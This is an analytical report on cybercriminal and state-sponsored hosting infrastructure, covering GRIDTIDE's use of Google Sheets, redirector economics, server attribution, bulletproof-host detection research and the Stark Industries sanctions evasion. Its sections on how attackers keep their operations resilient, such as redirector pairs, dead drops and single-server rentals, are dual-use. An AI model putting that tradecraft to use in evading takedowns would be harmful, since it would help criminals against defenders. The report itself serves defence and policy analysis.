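In February 2026 Google announced that it had disrupted a campaign whose malware, GRIDTIDE, received commands through a Google spreadsheet. The attackers had broken into at least 53 organizations in 42 countries, mainly telecommunications companies and government bodies, according to IMDA's *UNC2814 “GRIDTIDE” Cyber-Espionage Campaign Against Global Telecoms*, an advisory from Singapore's media and telecoms regulator. Google suspects a group linked to China that it has tracked since 2017. Security Affairs' *Google GTIG disrupted China-linked APT UNC2814 halting attacks on 53 orgs* reports that the group probably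 infected organizations in more than 20 other countries.

GRIDTIDE could run commands and move files on an infected machine. It relied on Google Sheets working as Google intended and did not exploit any flaw in the product. SecurityBrief UK notes that GRIDTIDE's traffic can look like ordinary cloud use, which makes it hard to detect without close monitoring of outbound connections.

The attackers' dependence on Google also made them vulnerable. Google shut down all the cloud projects the group controlled, disabled its accounts and revoked its access to the spreadsheets. A group that spreads its servers over many hosting companies doesn't face this risk. *Google Strengthens Global Cybersecurity After Dismantling a Vast Digital Espionage Network*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes the operation as largely neutralized and reports no known new activity linked to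 it.

The response was thorough but late. Google published technical traces of the group's servers that went back to at least 2023, so the group had probably been operating for more than two years. It may still be active despite the lack of new reports, because spies who lose one service can switch to another. For example, BlueBravo, a state-sponsored group that Recorded Future tracks, had used Trello, Firebase and Dropbox before it moved from the note-taking service Notion to Microsoft OneDrive.

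### Why losing a redirector costs little

A redirector is a disposable server that hides an attacker's main server by relaying its traffic. Victims' computers have only the redirector's address.

Suppose a criminal group controls 1,000 infected office computers. It rents ten redirectors for $35 a month each, MaxiDed's median price for a VPS that allowed abuse. Its main server is a dedicated machine that costs $146 a month. Each infected computer has the addresses of two redirectors, so each redirector is a contact for 200 computers.

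A bank finds one of the redirectors and persuades the hosting company to shut it down. The 200 computers that used it switch to their other address, so the group loses none of them. It spends another $35 on a replacement redirector.

Suppose two redirectors go down on the same day. Ten redirectors can form 45 different pairs, so if the group has assigned the pairs evenly, about 22 of the 1,000 computers (1,000 / 45) lose both of their contacts. The group can still reach them if the malware can also check a dead drop on a social media page, where the group can post the address of a new redirector. The trusted site and the redirectors protect each other, because defenders can't block the site and the group can easily replace a redirector.

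If the group loses the main server, the redirectors have nowhere to send their traffic, and all 1,000 computers stop receiving orders. A group with a good backup might recover within a day. It would be in much more trouble if police had seized the server and could read it, because the server may hold the stolen data, the addresses of all ten redirectors and records of who logged in to run them. Researchers used MaxiDed's seized databases to identify its merchants and 394 of the hosting companies it had used.

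| | One redirector | Main server |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | $35 | $146, plus rebuilding |
| Computers out of contact | None | All 1,000, until the group restores a backup |
| What police could learn from it | Where it sends traffic, and which victims connect to it | Possibly the whole operation |

A redirector can help investigators because its hosting company can see the address it forwards traffic to. That address may belong to another redirector, though.

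### Layers in real operations

GrayBravo, a criminal operation that appeared in early 2025, used this kind of layering. Its main product is CastleLoader, malware that gets into a computer and then installs other malware, such as infostealers. Victims often infected themselves by copying a malicious command from a fake Cloudflare page. Recorded Future found that victims' computers contacted one tier of servers, which handled several kinds of malware, and that the campaigns were managed from separate systems behind it. Several groups with different targets and methods and no technical overlap used CastleLoader, so GrayBravo probably rents it to others.

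Redirectors are hard to count because they exist to hide what is behind them. One indication of their use comes from Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation program that criminals also use widely. A version of its settings designed for redirectors accounted for about 22% of the victim activity that Recorded Future observed in 2025 for Cobalt Strike and similar tools. The victims were in 54 countries, down from 118 in 2024.

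State-sponsored Chinese groups use redirectors on a much larger scale. Their relay networks consist of rented VPSs, hacked home routers and other devices, and the groups can send traffic through a device near the target. Private Chinese companies run some of these networks for several groups at once, so an investigator who recognizes a relay may still not know which group was using it.

BlueAlpha, a Russian state-sponsored group, often gives the same malware several ways to reach its servers. These include Cloudflare tunnels, dead drops on Telegram, and fast flux (rapidly changing the addresses behind a domain name). Recorded Future concludes that BlueAlpha cares more about staying connected than about staying unnoticed.

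AI could reduce the work of setting up and replacing so many servers. As of March 2026, Recorded Future had not seen widespread use of AI to manage malicious servers, but considered it a realistic possibility that attackers would use AI to replace servers faster.

### How investigators connect the servers

Attackers who set up many servers tend to configure them in similar ways. Intel 471 advises defenders to track groups of related servers instead of single addresses, using passive DNS, certificates, name servers and registration records. A certificate is a file that a server presents when it sets up an encrypted connection. If two apparently unrelated servers present the same self-made certificate, the same person probably configured both. A certificate from a large public issuer is much weaker evidence of a link, since millions of honest websites use the same issuers.

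As with snowshoe spam, one common trait is weak evidence, but several together can be strong. Suppose a scan covers a million rented servers. One percent are at a particular host, one percent show the same default web page, and one percent have certificates with the same odd feature. If the traits are independent, we would expect one server to have all three (1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Ten such servers would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

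However, the traits may not be independent. If the host sets up every customer's server with this page and this kind of certificate, all 10,000 of its servers will match, though most have no connection to the attacker. Investigators therefore need to know which traits the attacker chose and which came with the server.

Recorded Future describes a North Korean group, TAG-163, that usually registered its domains with Namecheap, used certificates from Sectigo, left a standard Windows page on its servers and rented most of them from the hosting company Evoxt. Each choice is ordinary, but the combination helps identify the group.

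Analysts can use timing to tell operations apart as well as to link them. TAG-144, which targets South American government bodies, mainly in Colombia, had five clusters of activity between May 2024 and July 2025. Recorded Future distinguished them by when their domains and servers were active, and by their choice of servers, malware and targets.

The way attackers hide their pages can help identify them. PurpleAlpha, another North Korean group, used 759 domains and 54 servers in 2025. Its phishing sites showed the malicious page only to visitors who arrived with the correct link, which kept out most researchers. The group kept changing its domains and servers, but this filtering was the most persistent sign of its work.

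Copies of Cobalt Strike contain a "watermark", a number that researchers believe corresponds to the buyer's license. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet* (2025) used watermarks to follow servers over time. The most common watermarks each appeared on more than 100 machines, often because many criminals were using the same pirated copy, so they don't help identify a particular attacker. Rare watermarks are more useful, though the watermark changed at 14 addresses during the study.

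Attackers who use trusted sites leave fewer of these traces. An attacker using a Google spreadsheet doesn't have to register a domain or obtain a certificate, so investigators depend more on malware samples and evidence from infected computers. The platform holds the best remaining records, such as who opened the account and what else they did with it.

### How long do the servers last?

Censys, which continually scans the whole internet, measured how long command-and-control servers stayed online during April 2025. Half of the Cobalt Strike servers disappeared within five days, while a quarter lasted 19 days or more. The median server for Viper, a similar attack tool, lasted 18.5 days.

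| | Median | Mean | Longest-lived quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 5 days | 11.2 days | 19 days or more |
| Viper | 18.5 days | 17.4 days | 30 days |

The real lifetimes must be longer, because Censys looked at only 30 days, and a server that ran from January to June would be recorded as lasting only that long. At least a quarter of the Viper servers were online for the whole period, so these figures don't show how long they lasted.

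A server that goes offline may also come back. When Censys tracked Cobalt Strike servers by watermark, the measured median lifetime rose slightly, from four days to six, which means some apparent shutdowns were only interruptions.

Security companies also use Cobalt Strike for authorized tests, which may need a server for only a few days, so a server that disappears quickly was not necessarily abandoned by a criminal or shut down by its host. Scans also find only servers that answer them, so they may miss a main server that is well hidden behind redirectors, which is the one its owner most wants to keep. In *Long-Term Persistence of Attacker Infrastructure Across DNS Intelligence and Honeypot Observations*, Zhou used decoy computers to study attackers and found that a small number of servers were behind many of the attacks. Zhou warns that defenders who watch for only a short time may miss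 the long-lived servers.

For the typical Cobalt Strike server, though, defenders' speed matters. If a defender takes three days to find a server that lasts five days and add it to a blocklist, the block is useful for only two days.

### Which companies host the most?

Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counted 14,952 botnet command-and-control servers between January and June 2026, 30% fewer than in the previous six months. It ranks hosting companies by how many new servers appeared on their networks and, separately, by how many were active. The table shows some of the leading companies and each company's share of the 14,952 servers.

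| Company | Newly observed | Share | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | 1,017 | 6.8% | 77 |
| Stark Industries | 931 | 6.2% | Not in the top 20 |
| ColoCrossing | 589 | 3.9% | Not in the top 20 |
| Alibaba | 588 | 3.9% | 71 |
| Virtualine | 382 | 2.6% | 16 |
| Amazon | 335 | 2.2% | 41 |
| Tencent | 302 | 2.0% | 35 |
| Microsoft | 172 | 1.2% | 25 |

DigitalOcean, Alibaba, Amazon, Tencent and Microsoft together hosted about 16% of the new servers, so a defender who watched only these well-known clouds would miss most of them. The top 20 companies hosted 48%.

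A low number of active servers is not good evidence that a host responds well to complaints. Spamhaus says that many new servers may point to poor vetting of customers, and many active ones to a failure to deal with abuse. But Stark Industries, which Spamhaus calls a bulletproof host, had at most 14 active servers, fewer than Amazon or Google. Perhaps Stark's customers replaced their servers quickly.

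State-sponsored groups rent from ordinary companies too. In 2025, Recorded Future found Russian groups using DigitalOcean, OVH and Hetzner, among others, and Iranian groups using OVH, Hetzner and Worldstream. The Constant Company, which runs the cloud service Vultr, hosted servers for Chinese, Russian and North Korean groups.

Cloudflare is missing from both of Spamhaus's rankings, but Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2025) ranks it first among hosting networks for phishing attacks from May to July 2025. The difference is partly because Cloudflare mostly acts as a reverse proxy. It receives a website's visitors at its own addresses and passes their requests to a server elsewhere, so for a criminal it works much like a redirector. As Bayer and colleagues explain, outsiders then see Cloudflare's address instead of the server's. The share of abuse on major platforms therefore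 depends on whether one counts the address victims reach or the server that stores the content.

### Do the platforms do enough?

Cloudflare's unusually detailed *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2025 lists 258,592 phishing reports about pages that Cloudflare hosts. Cloudflare or its customer acted on 69% of them (177,864), up from 31% in the first half of the year. Cloudflare also acted 237,822 times on its own initiative.

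In Cloudflare's *Abuse Processes Transparency Report* for the second half of 2024, more than a third of phishing reports concerned material that was already gone or the company had already dealt with. The lower rate therefore doesn't mean that Cloudflare ignored the other reports.

In the second half of 2025, software resolved 89% of the phishing reports, in a median time of less than an hour. Reports of any kind that people had to handle took a median of 154 hours, or more than six days. That figure includes the time Cloudflare gives customers to respond, and it covers copyright and trademark disputes as well as phishing. Half of all Cobalt Strike servers stay online for less than 154 hours.

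The main dispute is about websites that Cloudflare protects but doesn't host. Cloudflare says it can't remove material from someone else's server, so it generally forwards complaints to the hosting company. If Cloudflare dropped the customer, the website would still be online. Cloudflare does put warning pages in front of phishing and other technical abuse, and took 427,125 such actions in the second half of 2025, not counting those it took as a domain registrar.

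Spamhaus' *Too big to care?* (2024) replies that Cloudflare is only being asked to stop serving the people responsible, not to delete the material. Because Cloudflare hides the hosting company's identity, the host's reputation doesn't suffer and it has little reason to give up a paying customer. The host may ignore a complaint that Cloudflare forwards, or hand it to the criminal. Spamhaus had 1,201 unresolved listings against Cloudflare in July 2024, and 10.05% of the domains on its domain blocklist used Cloudflare's name servers.

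The 10% figure doesn't suggest that criminals prefer Cloudflare more than other people do. Prince and Starzak wrote in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* in 2022 that more than 20% of the web relied directly on the company. The two percentages measure different things, though, since many blocklisted domains have no real website.

Spamhaus has the better argument about hidden servers. Cloudflare's forwarding of a complaint may be enough if the hosting company is honest, but it won't help if the host is bulletproof. Dropping the customer would often reveal the server's real address, which blocklists could then include, though the website would stay up. The owner could find another proxy, but that would take some time and effort. Spamhaus, itself a Cloudflare customer, also argues that Cloudflare saves money by forwarding complaints automatically and avoiding deeper investigations.

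When researchers told the games platform Steam that Vidar was using its profile pages as dead drops, Steam declined to act because it judged that its users' freedom to share information mattered more, according to Recorded Future. That decision is hard to defend for a page whose only purpose is to direct malware to its server, and removing it would have restricted few real users.

Attackers also switch providers under pressure. The operators of the infostealer Lumma routinely hid its servers behind Cloudflare until Microsoft and law enforcement agencies acted against it in May 2025. They then moved mostly to hosts that Recorded Future suspects of catering to criminals, even though those hosts' networks are much easier to block. Some of yalishanda's customers later moved the other way, to Cloudflare. Lumma still accounted for more than 35% of the infostealer command-and-control servers that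 Recorded Future detected in 2025, partly because it had been so active before the operation.

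## Can outsiders detect bulletproof resellers inside legitimate networks?

To find a bulletproof reseller rather than just one of its servers, an outsider has to examine a unit larger than a single address and smaller than an autonomous system. The natural choice is a sub-allocation, such as Larkspur's sixteen addresses at Northfield.

Researchers have identified bulletproof resellers' IP address blocks, but mainly where the provider recorded the block in WHOIS and the reseller kept it for several months. Many bulletproof hosts don't meet either condition.

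### Following suspicious customers at OVH

Mahjoub (2014), a researcher at the security company OpenDNS, tracked such blocks largely by hand. In late 2013, criminals were renting small ranges of IP addresses from OVH's Canadian business to host Nuclear, a kit that infects the computers of people who visit a web page. ARIN's records showed an ID for the customer who had reserved each range. Once a customer had used one range for Nuclear, Mahjoub could suspect any new range under the same ID before anyone used it to do harm.

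Between December 2013 and March 20, 2014, these customers reserved 86 ranges containing 608 addresses, and used 360 of the addresses maliciously. All the ranges were inside four OVH blocks with 73,728 addresses in total. Blocking all four would also have blocked about 120 other addresses for each one the criminals had reserved.

The servers in a range also typically ran the same versions of the same programs, which anyone can discover by connecting to them. Mahjoub reports that the customer IDs and this "fingerprint" together predicted the next attack addresses with "practically no false positives", but gives no count.

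The criminals soon adapted. On February 7 they moved to a Ukrainian host. The European registry, RIPE, doesn't always show who has reserved a range, but the new servers had identical setups, so the fingerprint still worked. They moved to a Russian provider a week later and returned to OVH on February 22, this time using addresses that had previously hosted other content. Later they made more use of OVH's European addresses, for which customer records were harder to get. They also began switching on servers one or a few at a time, just before an attack, instead of switching on a whole range in order.

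### How the classifier works

Alrwais and colleagues automated the search across the whole IPv4 internet. They first identified the existing address blocks from 25 snapshots of the five regional registries' records, taken ten days apart from December 2015 to August 2016. The records don't reliably show whether a block is a sub-allocation, so the researchers counted any block that fits inside a larger one as a sub-allocation. For example, 203.0.113.64/28 counted because it fits inside its parent block, 203.0.113.0/24.

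This produced more than 8 million sub-allocations. The researchers kept those that contained no smaller blocks, hosted more than ten domains according to passive DNS, and had more than a quarter of their addresses in use. Larkspur's block would qualify with eleven domains on five addresses. About 192,000 blocks qualified on a typical day.

They then calculated 14 features for each block.

| Subject | Features | How a bulletproof block should differ |
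|---|---|---|
| Registration (2) | Size and age of the block | It is younger, because criminals move on |
| Surrounding network (1) | The AS's reputation score | The score is slightly worse |
| Domains (5) | Their number, age and daily turnover, how often people look them up, and how much of the block's life it has appeared in DNS | Customers come and go quickly |
| Addresses (6) | Their number, age, turnover and uptime, and two measures of how much of the block is in use | The host rotates addresses but wants income from all of them |

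In the training data, malicious blocks were about 1,000 days old on average and clean ones about 3,000. The researchers chose several features because they would be expensive to fake. A host could leave half its addresses empty to look more normal, but it would still have to pay for the empty ones. It could also keep domains in one place for longer, but that would leave more time for them to be blocklisted.

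The classifier was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. Each tree applied a series of tests to a block's features, such as whether the block was more than two years old. The researchers trained the classifier on 891 malicious blocks, nearly all from Spamhaus's register of known spam operations, and 818 blocks belonging to 100 leading hosting companies. They treated the hosting companies' blocks as clean, although Spamhaus's records contained reports about many of these hosts.

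### Excellent results on the easy cases

Alrwais and colleagues divided the labeled blocks into five parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. The classifier flagged 98% of the malicious blocks (its recall) and 1.6% of the clean ones (its false positive rate). Of the blocks it flagged, 1.5% were clean (its false discovery rate).

These blocks were probably easier to classify than most. Spamhaus had already identified the malicious ones, and a leading hosting company doesn't look much like a small reseller, whether legitimate or malicious. The researchers acknowledge that their lists may be biased toward extreme cases. The same model did worse on blocks it had not been trained on.

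| Test blocks | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Malicious blocks in cross-validation | 98% |
| Blocks that known spam operations had since left | 55% |
| 21 blocks containing addresses the researchers bought from bulletproof hosts | 33% |
| Blocks hosting websites that had been popular for years | 4.5% |
| 112 supposedly clean blocks from other leading hosting companies | 43% |

The purchases are the most realistic test, and the classifier flagged only seven of the 21 blocks. It may have been right not to flag some of the others, since one bad address doesn't make a whole block malicious. But anyone relying on the classifier would still have accepted traffic from most of the hosting the researchers bought.

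A second version, trained with a smaller but more carefully chosen clean set, caught two-thirds of the purchases. It also flagged 40,000 blocks in a single snapshot, twice as many as the first. The researchers used the first version because they preferred missing more bad blocks to flagging more good ones.

The 48 blocks that make up the 43% all belonged to one cloud company, LanLogic, and dated from 1997. The researchers suspect that blocks this old had inevitably hosted some abuse. Mistakes concentrated at one company are better than 48 unrelated ones, but all of LanLogic's customers could have ended up on a blocklist.

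### Were the 39,000 flagged blocks really malicious?

Over the 25 snapshots, the classifier flagged 39,000 blocks in 3,200 networks. Fifty of those networks contained more than half of the flagged blocks. One flagged block of sixteen addresses had been used in a spam campaign that ran for more than 19 months.

No complete list of bulletproof blocks exists, so Alrwais and colleagues checked their results indirectly. They examined 20 flagged blocks by hand and judged one to be a mistake. However, they replaced any block they couldn't decide about, which removed the hardest cases. Even without that problem, one mistake in 20 is compatible with a true error rate from almost zero to about 25%.

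They also checked whether blocks had later disappeared from WHOIS. This had happened to 78% of the known malicious blocks, but only 5.5% of the flagged ones and 3.3% of the clean ones, so by this measure the flagged blocks look much more like the clean group. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a Spamhaus listing gives a provider a reason to remove a customer, and many flagged blocks had no such listing. Even so, the result does not seem to support the classifier.

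Another check was more favorable, because flagged blocks had hosted many more now-defunct domains than clean blocks had. But the classifier already looks for domains that come and go quickly, so we would expect this even if some blocks were wrongly flagged.

### The base-rate problem

The 1.5% false discovery rate doesn't apply to the internet as a whole, because 52% of the blocks in the cross-validation test were malicious. Malicious blocks are surely much rarer among the 192,000 that the classifier scanned. The rarer they are, the larger the share of flagged blocks that will be false alarms, even if the classifier works as well as it did in the test.

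Suppose it still catches 98% of bad blocks and wrongly flags 1.6% of clean ones. If 10% of the 192,000 blocks are bad, it flags 18,816 of the 19,200 bad blocks and 2,765 of the 172,800 clean ones. About 87% of the flagged blocks are then bad (18,816 / 21,581).

| Share of all blocks that are bad | Bad blocks flagged | Clean blocks flagged | Flagged blocks that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52%, as in the test | 98,099 | 1,470 | 98.5% |
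| 10% | 18,816 | 2,765 | 87% |
| 2% | 3,763 | 3,011 | 56% |

Nobody knows what share of blocks are actually bad. The classifier flagged about 20,000 blocks per snapshot, which is what we would expect if roughly 9% were bad and the error rates from the test held. About 86% of the flags would then be correct. But if the false positive rate was really 4.5%, as it was for blocks hosting popular websites, only about 60% of the flags would be correct, and about 8,000 innocent blocks would have been flagged. The 4.5% rate may be too high, since some of the blocks hosting popular websites may also have hosted abuse.

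A list that is 60% to 86% correct can help an investigator decide where to look first. A mail filter could also use it to add a point or two to a message's spam score, as SURFnet did with suspected snowshoe domains. Refusing all traffic from the flagged blocks would be much harder to justify.

### Four months is often too late

The classifier flagged 17,000 of the 39,000 blocks in the first snapshot. It flagged the others after an average of 130 days, because enough DNS activity had to build up first. Blocks that data centers took back and recycled had lasted 121 days on average. If both figures were typical, a reseller would have left nine days before the block was flagged, and the listing would hurt the next customer.

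The classifier could still catch blocks that lasted longer than usual. Recycled blocks at internet service providers, for example, lasted 630 days on average. However, the 130-day average includes only blocks that the classifier eventually flagged, so it leaves out any that disappeared too soon to be flagged.

The classifier can find very little at some providers. At ColoCrossing, it flagged only 44 of roughly 7,000 sub-allocations, compared with half of those at Peg Tech. Alrwais and colleagues attribute the low count to ColoCrossing recycling address blocks and moving them among subsidiaries with separate networks, though they couldn't tell whether the company did this to avoid detection or for ordinary business reasons.

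The 44 blocks don't show that recall was below 1%, because nobody knows how many of the 7,000 were malicious. Timing probably doesn't fully explain the result, since ColoCrossing's blocks lasted about 200 days, longer than the classifier usually needed.

The researchers hoped a future system could judge a block when a provider registers it, by looking at who keeps registering and dropping blocks. This would be much faster but would depend even more on WHOIS.

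### Servers that WHOIS doesn't connect to a reseller

The classifier relies on the assumptions that bulletproof hosts have reseller agreements with their upstream providers and that the providers record the resellers' blocks in WHOIS. Noroozian and colleagues tested both assumptions with MaxiDed's seized records. Neither was generally true of MaxiDed, whose merchants mostly rented servers as ordinary customers.

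The researchers chose 22 reputable providers that they thought were more likely than others to keep good records, and looked up ten of MaxiDed's bulletproof servers at each. WHOIS showed a sub-allocation to a smaller company for only 24% of the servers, and none of the records mentioned MaxiDed. Some of the smaller companies may have been honest resellers that had unknowingly rented a server to a merchant. The researchers concluded that the other 76% of the servers would have evaded the classifier.

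Better records wouldn't have solved this. A merchant who rents one server for a month doesn't need a block of addresses, so the provider has nothing to register. And because most of MaxiDed's customers chose leases of one to three months, many servers would have been gone before the classifier had enough data.

Ordinary blocklists also did badly. Noroozian and colleagues compared MaxiDed's addresses with several leading abuse feeds. The best feed in 2016 flagged 85 of 985 addresses (9%), and the best in 2017 flagged 40 of 906 (4%). The rates were low partly because the feeds cover spam, phishing and malware, while many of MaxiDed's customers wanted servers for file sharing or pirated films.

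MaxiDed was only one host, so it doesn't prove that the classifier is useless. The classifier can still detect a reseller that holds its own registered block for a year. But a host that knows about the method can avoid detection by renting servers one at a time, which MaxiDed's merchants were already doing for commercial reasons.

### What else can outsiders use?

Server fingerprints don't depend on WHOIS, but they can be misleading. Sophos' *Malicious use of virtual machine infrastructure*, published in February 2026, examines a pattern in the names of Windows servers that criminals used. ITPro's *Ransomware gangs are sharing virtual machines to wage cyber attacks* reports that thousands of servers used by attackers had the same automatically generated names.

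Servers can share these suspicious names without belonging to one very large criminal group, because the standard Windows templates in VMmanager, a commercial program for creating virtual machines, always produce the same names. Sophos rented a Windows server from a host that used VMmanager, and it came with one of the names. Sophos then installed a trial copy of the program and got the same result. A match therefore shows which template someone used but doesn't identify who rented the server.

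Some bulletproof hosts lease their addresses through brokers, so other researchers have studied leased blocks. In *Sublet Your Subnet* (2024), Du, Fontugne and colleagues developed a way to identify leased blocks from outside. When they checked it against known cases, 98% of the blocks it identified as leased were in fact leased. They estimated that 4.1% of the blocks announced on the internet were leased in April 2024, and that leased space was five times more likely to be abused than other space. *From Scarcity to Opportunity* used data from the leasing market and found a smaller difference, with leased blocks 2.89 times more likely to appear on blocklists in February 2025.

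A lease is a reason for closer attention, but investigators who checked only leased blocks would miss most abuse. If 4.1% of blocks are leased and these are five times more likely to be abused, they make up about 18% of abused blocks. If they are 2.89 times more likely, the share is 11%. The share may grow, since *The Threat Landscape of IP Leasing in the RPKI Era* (Li, Xu and Chung) reports about 45,000 leased blocks, up from 35,000 four years earlier.

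A defender also needs to know who else a block would affect. *Uncovering IP Address Hosting Types Behind Malicious Websites* (2021) used machine learning to distinguish kinds of hosting, because blocklists don't show whether an address also serves innocent websites. It found that the overwhelming majority of malicious domains were on shared hosting. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) likewise ranked major cloud companies and content delivery networks highest among networks hosting attack domains. It recommends automated takedowns coordinated with these companies.

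Investigators can also look for sellers' advertisements. The Telegram classifier built by Ricaldi and colleagues does this, and it works whether or not a host's addresses appear in WHOIS. In a manual check, between 78% and 84% of the messages it flagged offered some kind of infrastructure, but so did five of the 50 sampled messages it had not flagged. Sellers claimed to be bulletproof in 26% of messages from the busiest quarter of accounts, compared with 1% from the quietest quarter.

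Advertisements don't usually reveal which servers the seller will provide. To find out, researchers have to ask for a test address or buy hosting, as Alrwais and colleagues did, and sellers may refuse. One Russian host asked them why they didn't speak Russian, accepted their bitcoin payment, and returned it within minutes because it suspected they were security researchers.

### What only the provider can see

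Northfield has an account for every direct customer, so it doesn't need passive DNS to learn that someone is renting its servers. It can also compare accounts that look unrelated from outside.

| | Outsiders | The provider |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | A name in WHOIS, if the provider registered one | Contact details, payments and the addresses from which the customer logs in |
| What a server does | Its domains, its visible software and attacks that victims report | How much traffic it sends and where, but usually not what encrypted traffic contains |
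| Who is behind a reseller | Rarely visible | Often only the reseller |
| The customer's activity elsewhere | Possibly many networks | Only its own network |

If a merchant opens six accounts at Northfield under different names, an outsider sees six unrelated servers. Northfield may notice that three of them were paid for with the same card, or that someone logged in to all six from one address within ten minutes. If one server begins contacting thousands of strangers' computers an hour, Northfield can notice the same day, but the classifier might take months.

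Outsiders can sometimes use payment records to find links between hosting companies. When Alrwais and colleagues bought a reseller package from Hudson Valley Host, which appeared to be separate from ColoCrossing, the bitcoin invoice named ColoCrossing's parent company as the seller.

Many providers don't look for abuse in the information they have. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of hosting companies, found that most monitor their systems to keep the service reliable. Only a minority reported actively assessing the security of their customers' environments, and some relied mainly on customers to report problems. This is understandable for a company that sells cheap servers, since closer monitoring costs money and customers may find it intrusive. As a result, a bulletproof reseller can go unnoticed by the only company able to connect its accounts.

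CISA recommends that internet service providers vet new customers and share what they learn about malicious addresses. Sharing matters most against sellers who use many providers. One of MaxiDed's two leading merchants used 276.

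## Have sanctions and seizures stopped hosts that can rename themselves and move?

Hosting companies can close a bulletproof host's accounts, but only governments can arrest its operators, seize its servers or ban other companies from doing business with it. American, British, Australian and EU authorities have acted against such hosts since early 2025. In the three cases with the best public evidence, at least part of the service kept running afterward.

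### How Stark Industries changed its name

The Moldovan brothers Iurie and Ivan Neculiti set up Stark Industries Solutions in Britain on February 10, 2022, two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Stark soon became a base for NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic. Ivan called Stark a "white label" brand, meaning that resellers could use it to sell servers from the brothers' main company, PQ Hosting, without PQ dealing with the customers. CORRECTIV's *Hacks and Propaganda*, a 2024 investigation by a German nonprofit newsroom, suggests that Stark was a shell for PQ Hosting. Its cheapest virtual private server in the Netherlands cost €5.99 a month, about what an ordinary budget host might charge.

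Stark had its own autonomous system (AS) and its own blocks of addresses, unlike MaxiDed's merchants, who were pure resellers. Recorded Future used registry records to reconstruct what happened to the AS and address blocks in 2025.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 10–13 | Stark moves Russian address blocks to UFO Hosting, a Moscow company less than two months old |
| May 8 | Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reports, from a leaked EU document, that sanctions on the brothers are coming |
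| May 13–16 | A registry entry for PQ Hosting Plus, in Moldova, appears and takes over Stark's AS number |
| May 20 | The EU sanctions Stark and the two brothers |
| May 29 | PQ Hosting becomes THE.Hosting, run by a Dutch company called WorkTitans, which starts to receive Stark's address blocks |
| June 23–24 | WorkTitans gets an AS number of its own |

By mid-May, UFO Hosting was announcing 21 blocks of 256 addresses each. Every block registered to UFO itself had come from Stark. The WHOIS history of another block shows that Stark, PQ Hosting Plus and WorkTitans held it in turn.

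None of these transfers required anyone to move a server, because changing the name in a registry record doesn't affect the machines that use the addresses. A customer could have kept the same server and address throughout and noticed only a different company name on the invoice.

The leak gave the brothers twelve days' warning, but most of the Russian transfers took place on April 13, before the leak. Recorded Future infers that the brothers probably expected sanctions by then, though the records give only the dates the blocks moved.

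### What gave the link away

On paper, WorkTitans had nothing to do with hosting. It presented itself as a recruitment firm, on a website whose vacancy search didn't work.

The new companies, PQ Hosting Plus, UFO Hosting and WorkTitans, all listed the same Gmail address in the database of RIPE, the European registry. The address appeared in their "maintainers", the entries that control who may edit their records. Recorded Future traced it to Dmitrii Miasnikov, a Russian network operator who had used it in 2020 to submit nominations for the registry's board.

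PQ Hosting Plus also reused a phone number from the original PQ Hosting. Several of Stark's domain names led to addresses that now belonged to UFO. One of these names began with "bill-migration-db", so it was probably for moving billing records. webhosting.today (2026), a trade publication, says the connection "was not concealed at the network level."

The Gmail address is better evidence of a shared technician than of a shared owner, because one person can maintain registry records for several clients, and a Russian internet provider linked to Miasnikov sells this service. But the timing and the IP address blocks leave little doubt that the new companies took over Stark's business, whoever owned them.

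### Did the service ever stop?

Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective" because Stark's services had continued with "no significant or lasting disruption." This judgment was early, since most of the analysis ended five weeks after the sanctions.

Later measurements support it. GreyNoise, a company whose sensors record unsolicited internet traffic, saw the activity move from Stark's old AS number to the WorkTitans one. Traffic from the old network peaked between August 18 and September 15, 2025, fell sharply in late October and had almost disappeared by November 10. Traffic from the new one began to grow on August 25. The two networks behaved almost identically, and 24 of the 35 VPN services seen on the old network also appeared on the new one.

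The company therefore changed its name within days, but its traffic took months to change networks. A defender who blocked the old AS number in May would still have stopped much of the traffic in September but hardly any by mid-November.

GreyNoise also found that the operators needed fewer addresses on the new network to carry out the same activity. Neither GreyNoise nor Recorded Future shows whether Stark lost revenue or had trouble getting paid, which is where one would expect financial sanctions to hurt most.

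### The Dutch arrests

The EU's list did not include MIRhosting, a Dutch company that had been one of Stark's two main connections to the internet. Accounts differ on whether the EU sanctioned the other, PQ Hosting. KrebsOnSecurity says it did, but Recorded Future found that the sanctions text mentioned PQ Hosting several times and listed only Stark and the brothers. Recorded Future thinks leaving PQ Hosting off the list may have been a critical gap.

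In September 2025, KrebsOnSecurity published evidence linking MIRhosting to WorkTitans. Company records pointed to Youssef Zinad as the man behind WorkTitans. He had a MIRhosting email address, and the company's founder, Andrey Nesterenko, had earlier described him as part of MIRhosting's legal team.

Eight months later, on May 18, 2026, the Dutch financial crime agency FIOD arrested both men, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Investigators searched three businesses and two data centers and seized more than 800 servers. THE.Hosting's customers received a message saying the data on their servers was lost and could not be recovered.

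Willkie's *Dutch authorities arrest two men suspected of violating Russia sanctions* (2026) explains that FIOD suspects the men of making economic resources available to entities under EU sanctions, which would breach the Dutch Sanctions Act of 1977. The men are not accused of hacking or of hosting hackers. According to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026), investigators allege that part of Stark's infrastructure went to a new Dutch firm designed to get around the sanctions, and that a second Dutch firm connected it to the internet.

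MIRhosting denies the allegations and says it is cooperating with the authorities. It says it gave WorkTitans only electricity, a connection and space for servers, and had no access to the data on them. It also suspended its services to WorkTitans while it investigated. The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* quotes an earlier message in which Nesterenko said he cut ties with the brothers once they were on the list.

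Nesterenko also told KrebsOnSecurity that the move to THE.Hosting was not meant to evade sanctions, because the hardware and customers had gone to WorkTitans before they were imposed. WorkTitans had no entry in RIPE's database until May 28, eight days after the sanctions, but hardware and customer contracts can change hands without one, so the registry records neither confirm nor disprove this account. An early sale may not be a complete defense. According to CORRECTIV, prosecutors suspect that Nesterenko kept serving the brothers' network after the sanctions took effect. If so, much depends on whether the brothers really gave up the business.

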